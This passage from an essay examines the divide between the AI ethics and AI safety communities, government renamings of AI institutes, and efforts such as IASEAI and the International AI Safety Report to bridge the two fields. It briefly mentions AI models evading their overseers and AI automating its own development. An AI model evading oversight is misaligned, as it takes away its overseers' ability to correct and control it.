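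Field suggests that some experts doubt the danger because they don't know the research. Among experts who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% thought people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. But this gap may also exist because people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

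Field also had each respondent read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology, and opinions hardly changed. That counts somewhat against the explanation, though one short text can't replace knowledge of a literature, and only 87 people got past this stage. Field didn't ask about AI ethics terms, so the survey can't show whether "recourse" is better known.

### Governments redraw the words

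Governments have also changed how these words are used, with more effect on budgets and staff than philosophers' definitions have had. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 under Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, who said it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme ones, as The Independent reported. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced, in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*).

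Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, insisted that the institute's work would not change. Ten days later, his statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), said that the new name reflected the priorities the team had always had. That is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description. Kyle added that the department dealt with bias elsewhere, for example through its Fairness Innovation Challenge, and that the institute would still study dangers from the models themselves as well as from their misuse. Britain therefore dropped the name "AI safety" but kept the field's main concern, and it left bias, the main concern of AI ethics, to other teams.

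In June 2025, the Trump administration dropped the word "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported in late May that the planned name would keep the word, but the name announced on 3 June was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security. The statement directs CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and does not mention bias or fairness.

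Carvao (2025) described this as a turn away from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" towards speed and competitiveness. Risk mitigation is closer to AI safety and public accountability to AI ethics, so on this reading both communities lost. The word "bias" remained in use with another meaning. HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders* describes measures against "ideological bias" in the government's own AI tools, which refers to a model's politics rather than how it treats different groups of people.

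On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

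AI safety researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. In American government documents, the word now also covers software that sorts job applications. A researcher who asks a federal agency to restrict superintelligence has to explain that the request does not cover all AI.

### Labels or a contact language

"Safety", "alignment" and "harm" are loosely shared labels rather than a contact language in Galison's sense, because people don't use them to coordinate a task. They use them to gather under one heading, or to argue about who belongs there. Kyle could change "safety" to "security" and still say, with some plausibility, that the institute's work would stay the same. By contrast, redefining the radar engineers' "equivalent circuit" would have upset their calculations.

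"Red-teaming" and "robustness" are closer to what Galison calls a jargon, because people from either community can carry out the same test and compare results. Both communities took these terms from older technical fields, chiefly computer security and statistics, rather than developing them through exchange with each other. They are not yet close to sharing a pidgin. To handle a flaw report together, for example, they would have to agree on how serious the flaw is and who must answer for it, but "risk" and "accountability" are among the words they differ on most.

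## Attempts to work together and their results

Since at least 2018, researchers have published proposals to bring AI ethics and AI safety together, despite differences over words such as "risk" and "accountability". Most of the practical attempts came after the quarrels of 2023, and they include an association, an international report, open letters and campaigns in the US Congress.

### Proposals for cooperation

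In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, described the two sides as "presentists", who want attention on existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it on radically transformative AI. Baum proposed that everyone who wants AI to benefit society should instead unite against those who pursue it purely out of intellectual interest. A year later Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that near-term and long-term concerns are connected and that researchers should study the connections.

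Prunkl and Whittlestone think dividing researchers into two camps can mislead, because people join the same camp for different reasons. Someone may work on current AI because they want to help people alive today, because advanced AI seems too hard to predict, or because today's problems seem as serious as any later ones. News that advanced AI is close might change the mind of someone who thought it too remote to study, but would give the others less reason to switch.

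In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) made a more practical proposal based on the incompletely theorized agreement, an idea the legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed in constitutional law. People make such an agreement when they agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, two judges may both order a landlord to return a deposit, one because people should keep promises and the other because tenants would otherwise stop paying deposits. Stix and Maas mention the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a larger example.

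"Bridging the gap: the case for an 'Incompletely Theorized Agreement' on AI policy" (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommends that the two communities agree on policies without settling their underlying dispute when that dispute looks unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. One of its examples is regulating systems that let the authorities shape what people see and think. People worried about surveillance today could support such regulation, and so could people worried that one generation might use advanced AI to make its values permanent.

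Stix and Maas's main historical example of success is the campaign by technical and social scientists in the 1950s and 1960s against anti-ballistic missile systems, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. The scientists agreed on concrete policy goals, kept in touch with officials and Soviet scientists, and helped to bring about the 1972 treaty that limited such defences. This is good evidence that a united group of experts can influence policy, but weaker evidence for incompletely theorized agreements, in which people agree on policy without agreeing on the underlying theory. Stix and Maas also credit the scientists with spreading a new understanding of nuclear deterrence, so they seem to have shared a theory, which AI ethics and AI safety lack.

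Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement of this kind can break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. They add that it can cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. In their view, the worst outcome is agreement on a vague principle such as "responsible AI development", which hides the dispute and achieves nothing.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which people deal with the division.

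| Mode | What people do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other side | Personal attacks drive away newcomers and people with mixed views |
| Disengagement | Avoid comparing the two agendas, often by appealing to neutrality | Stereotypes go unchallenged |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Share a venue but keep to separate panels or tasks | Problems that belong to both fields get lost |
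| Critical bridging | Map disagreements openly and work together where they can | Compromise may weaken justified criticism |

Some researchers favour critical bridging, which could involve workshops where opponents test each other's claims, or jointly designed evaluations. They also accept confrontation if the critics have done the research, because it can expose hidden assumptions and show whose evidence people treat as authoritative.

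"Bridging" can mean connecting communities, reconciling worldviews or finding shared problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concentrate on shared problems and expect that work to bring the communities closer. The publication record gives some reason to doubt this, since researchers in the two fields already study many of the same subjects but seldom write papers together.

### An association and a workshop

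The most ambitious attempt is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). Its steering committee began work in May 2024, chaired by Stuart Russell, an expert the Future of Life Institute had consulted on its pause letter. The association became a non-profit that November and held its first conference in February 2025 at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. When the humanitarian organisation CDAC Network announced that it had joined, it put the membership at more than 2,000.

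People from AI ethics have a formal role in the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. According to CDAC Network, the association's council has a committee on community whose members include Margaret Mitchell, Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute. Mitchell said in 2023 that the pause letter's priorities benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. The institute now helps fund the association. The institute's grant pages, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) and a 2026 page of the same name, list $1.85 million and $1.95 million for general support. Mitchell may not have changed her view of the letter, but she has agreed to serve in an organisation with people who backed it.

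The second conference took place at UNESCO's Paris headquarters in February 2026. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* reported that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a panel that included Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy and a speaker from the human rights group WITNESS. An AI audit firm announced in *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI'26* (Werner, 2026) that it would join a day-long workshop called "Who Watches the Watchers?"

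IASEAI also publishes peer-reviewed proceedings, and the second volume includes Roytburg and Miller's study of the division. In their preprint, they praise the association but observe that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They want joint tracks with reviewers from both fields, where technical and social scientists must write together. This rule would raise the number of joint papers, but some teams would add a co-author only to qualify, so joint papers alone would no longer be evidence that anyone had learned from the other field.

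A smaller attempt, the workshop on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR), began at the NeurIPS conference in 2023 and returned in 2024. Its first organisers included David Krueger and Samuel Bowman, who work on AI safety, and Su Lin Blodgett, who studies bias in language technology. It accepted work on both present harms and the risks of more capable models. A workshop costs little to run and reaches people who would not travel to a separate conference, but its participants usually return to their own research groups.

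### An international report that covered bias, then dropped it

Governments at the Bletchley summit asked for a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), was the work of 96 experts. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and the writers included Inioluwa Deborah Raji, the fairness researcher Hoda Heidari, and Emma Strubell, who co-wrote work on the environmental costs of language models. Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Alondra Nelson were among the senior advisers.

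Roytburg and Miller cite this edition as an example of international reports "largely neglecting the critical issues of bias and fairness", but its text doesn't support that claim. It has an eight-page section on bias, immediately before ten pages on loss of control. The bias section describes models that respond differently to African American English, and CV-screening software that often favours white women's names over Black women's. It lists nine sources of bias, from unrepresentative data to biased benchmarks, and discusses the mathematical conflict between definitions of fairness. It also calls a participatory approach essential, although safety papers rarely use one. Other sections cover privacy, copyright, jobs and the environment. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had already named biased outputs among the harms AI was causing.

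The criticism fits the next edition better. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, and acknowledged in a footnote that the previous edition also addressed bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The new edition has eight pages on loss of control and no section on bias. Raji, Heidari and Strubell were no longer among the writers, though Nelson remained a senior adviser, and Abigail Jacobs and Roel Dobbe were informal reviewers.

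Several people who had proposed bridges between the fields helped to write this narrower edition. Carina Prunkl was one of its two lead writers, and Charlotte Stix and Atoosa Kasirzadeh were in the writing group. Bengio says the change was meant to complement other efforts, including a new United Nations scientific panel that can consider fairness and human rights. The writers had full discretion over the content, though the British institute that provides staff for the report had itself dropped bias as a topic in February 2025, which might suggest political pressure.

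Dividing the work this way is reasonable if both reports have similar influence and their authors read each other's work. Otherwise, it clearly leaves the two communities working side by side but separately. A minister who reads only the safety report would learn how a model might evade its overseers but little about how it might discriminate.

### Statements with many signatures

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon. The accompanying text mentions lost civil liberties and economic disempowerment as well as extinction, so people could sign for different reasons, which makes the statement an incompletely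 theorized agreement. The agreement was mostly between people in AI safety, celebrities and figures from both ends of American politics, and fairness researchers were not prominent among the signatories.

A somewhat wider range of experts signed a call for international "red lines" on AI a month earlier. Its individual signatories include ÓhÉigeartaigh, the heads of several AI safety groups and Fadi Daou, who directs the ethics organisation Globethics. However, signing takes a few minutes and does not require meeting the other signatories.

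Daniel Kokotajlo, Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and others wrote a joint essay after publishing contrasting views of AI's future in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a scenario in which AI automates its own development and soon far exceeds human abilities. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. Narayanan has also done fairness research and wrote a textbook on it with Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt, who founded the FAT/ML workshop.

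That November, authors from both sides published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine *Asterisk*. They still disagreed about how fast AI would develop, but they agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should require more transparency and watch for a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research. Each side had to put its view in terms the other would accept, which is a fair test of interactional expertise. But the essay was mainly about the future, so it did little to settle disputes about discrimination or exploited labour.

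A year later, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan set out a position that fits neither community. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on its capabilities, and they don't assume that automated research will lead to superintelligence. They want to reform institutions and make society better able to withstand AI's harms.

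Many AI safety researchers would reply that institutions can't adapt in time if AI soon improves itself, and many in AI ethics would ask who gets to reform them. Yet all three authors contributed to both editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, as writers or senior advisers. People can evidently work on a safety report without sharing the outlook usually associated with AI safety.

### A common opponent in Congress

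Blogger Brad Leclerc argues in *Closing the Gap* that the real opponent of both communities is the anti-regulation lobby, which benefits while they quarrel. Leclerc points to Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that aims to raise $125 million.

The clearest test of this argument came in 2025. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped American states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The AI Now Institute and civil rights groups opposed it, partly because states were making most of the rules on matters such as biased hiring software. The Future of Life Institute and other safety groups opposed it because Congress had no national law to replace the state ones. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure.

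The two communities won without settling their differences, which counts against the idea that their disagreements help their opponents win. But their alliance may not have decided the vote. State officials of both parties, child-safety campaigners and musicians also fought the measure, and many Republicans dislike federal interference with state law.

Supporters of the measure tried again that autumn, and after Congress declined to act, President Trump signed an executive order in December directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic, a company that grew out of AI safety, had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have overridden some state laws. According to The Next Web, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording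 on state laws.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both on the American left, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. *Reason* reported that it would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. The left once often dismissed extinction as a billionaires' distraction, so the bill marks a real change in politics. But politicians can adopt AI safety's main demand without fairness researchers helping to write it.

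Encode, the youth group that wrote a joint letter with the Future of Life Institute in 2023, is the best candidate for a lasting tie between the two communities. It began in 2020 as a student campaign against a plan to replace cash bail in California with risk-assessment software, the kind of tool at issue in the COMPAS dispute. In 2024 it was a sponsor of SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risks from AI. Leclerc reports that OpenAI, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, then subpoenaed Encode for messages about a later safety bill. Encode shows that one organisation can work on both causes for years, but it is a campaign group and has not brought fairness and alignment researchers into the same laboratory.

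### Trading zones and missing evidence

Most of these attempts are at best fractionated trading zones, in which people cooperate freely but their communities stay separate. Several are not trading zones, because the participants never had to exchange methods or develop a shared vocabulary.

| Attempt | Closest type | What would show success |
|---|---|---|
| IASEAI | Fractionated, with hopes of an inter-language zone | Members who had published in only one field start writing papers with people from the other |
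| SoLaR workshops | Fractionated | Participants begin joint projects that continue after the workshop |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Fractionated | Officials use the bias and loss-of-control sections together |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | Weakly fractionated | Its writers and the UN panel use each other's findings |
| Superintelligence and red-lines statements | None | Signatories from different fields draft a detailed policy together |
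| *Common Ground* essay | Fractionated, through interactional experts | Other people in each camp accept its points and act on them |
| Campaign for state AI laws | None so far | The allies agree on what those laws should require |
| Sanders–Casar bill | None | People from both communities shape its definitions and exemptions |

Attendance and signatures are much easier to count than any of these results. For IASEAI, a researcher could compare members' co-authors and citations before and after they joined, with similar people who did not join as a control group. Without that control group, a rise in joint work might only mean that the association attracts people who already worked with both communities.

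None of the attempts is an enforced zone, since no law or employer made anyone take part. It is harder to judge whether any of them is subversive. An attempt would be subversive if researchers had to express complaints about power as measurable risks before an "AI safety" body would consider them, which is what critics of bridging the two communities fear.

### Refusals and the case against bridging

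Some people in AI ethics deliberately stay apart from the AI safety community. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors publicly rejected the 2023 pause letter, although Roytburg and Miller count "broad support" for the pause among the signs that the two communities agree. Gebru had already founded a separate research institute, DAIR, which according to Leclerc started with $3.7 million.

Leclerc also describes a missed opportunity to work together on better tests, which both communities need. In 2024 safety researchers showed that many AI safety benchmarks largely measure a model's general capability. According to Leclerc, ethics researchers took this as proof that safety work is for show, while safety researchers took it as a reason to make benchmarks more rigorous. No joint programme followed. Leclerc gives no examples of these reactions, so it is hard to tell how common they were.

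He blames the funders. He says safety donors would find a project that uses interpretability to study racial bias too concerned with justice, and ethics donors would find it too technical. Karvonen and Marks's hiring study was such a project, and Open Philanthropy supported Karvonen, so this kind of work can get funding, though it may still be harder to fund than most.

The more serious objection is that cooperation can make criticism less effective. Some ethics researchers, including Gebru according to Leclerc, think the companies have already captured AI safety's plans for regulation. A developer can pass a test for dangerous capabilities, announce that its model is safe and go on selling a product that harms people in other ways. The announcement is more convincing if respected critics helped design the test. Critics who depend on a company's invitation may also soften what they publish.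 The *Gender Shades* audit worked partly because it named companies in public and needed nobody's permission.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept much of this. They admit that by concentrating on problems the fields can share, they may underestimate the value of confrontation where compromise would lead to "ethics- or safety-washing". They reply that critical bridging keeps the disagreement visible, and that some disputes will require political negotiation. They don't explain how people should recognise when bridging should stop, which a sceptical ethicist would want to know before agreeing to collaborate.

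Leclerc replies that ethics researchers can build their own technical tools, ask their own questions and publish without the approval of anyone they distrust. This protects their independence, but it works best on models that anyone can download. To study the most capable closed models, they would still need companies to grant them access or a law requiring it.

Stix and Maas's advice to agree only on concrete policies offers some protection too. A company can endorse "responsible AI" without changing anything. But if it endorses a rule requiring developers to publish bias results for each group, anyone can check whether it has published its own.
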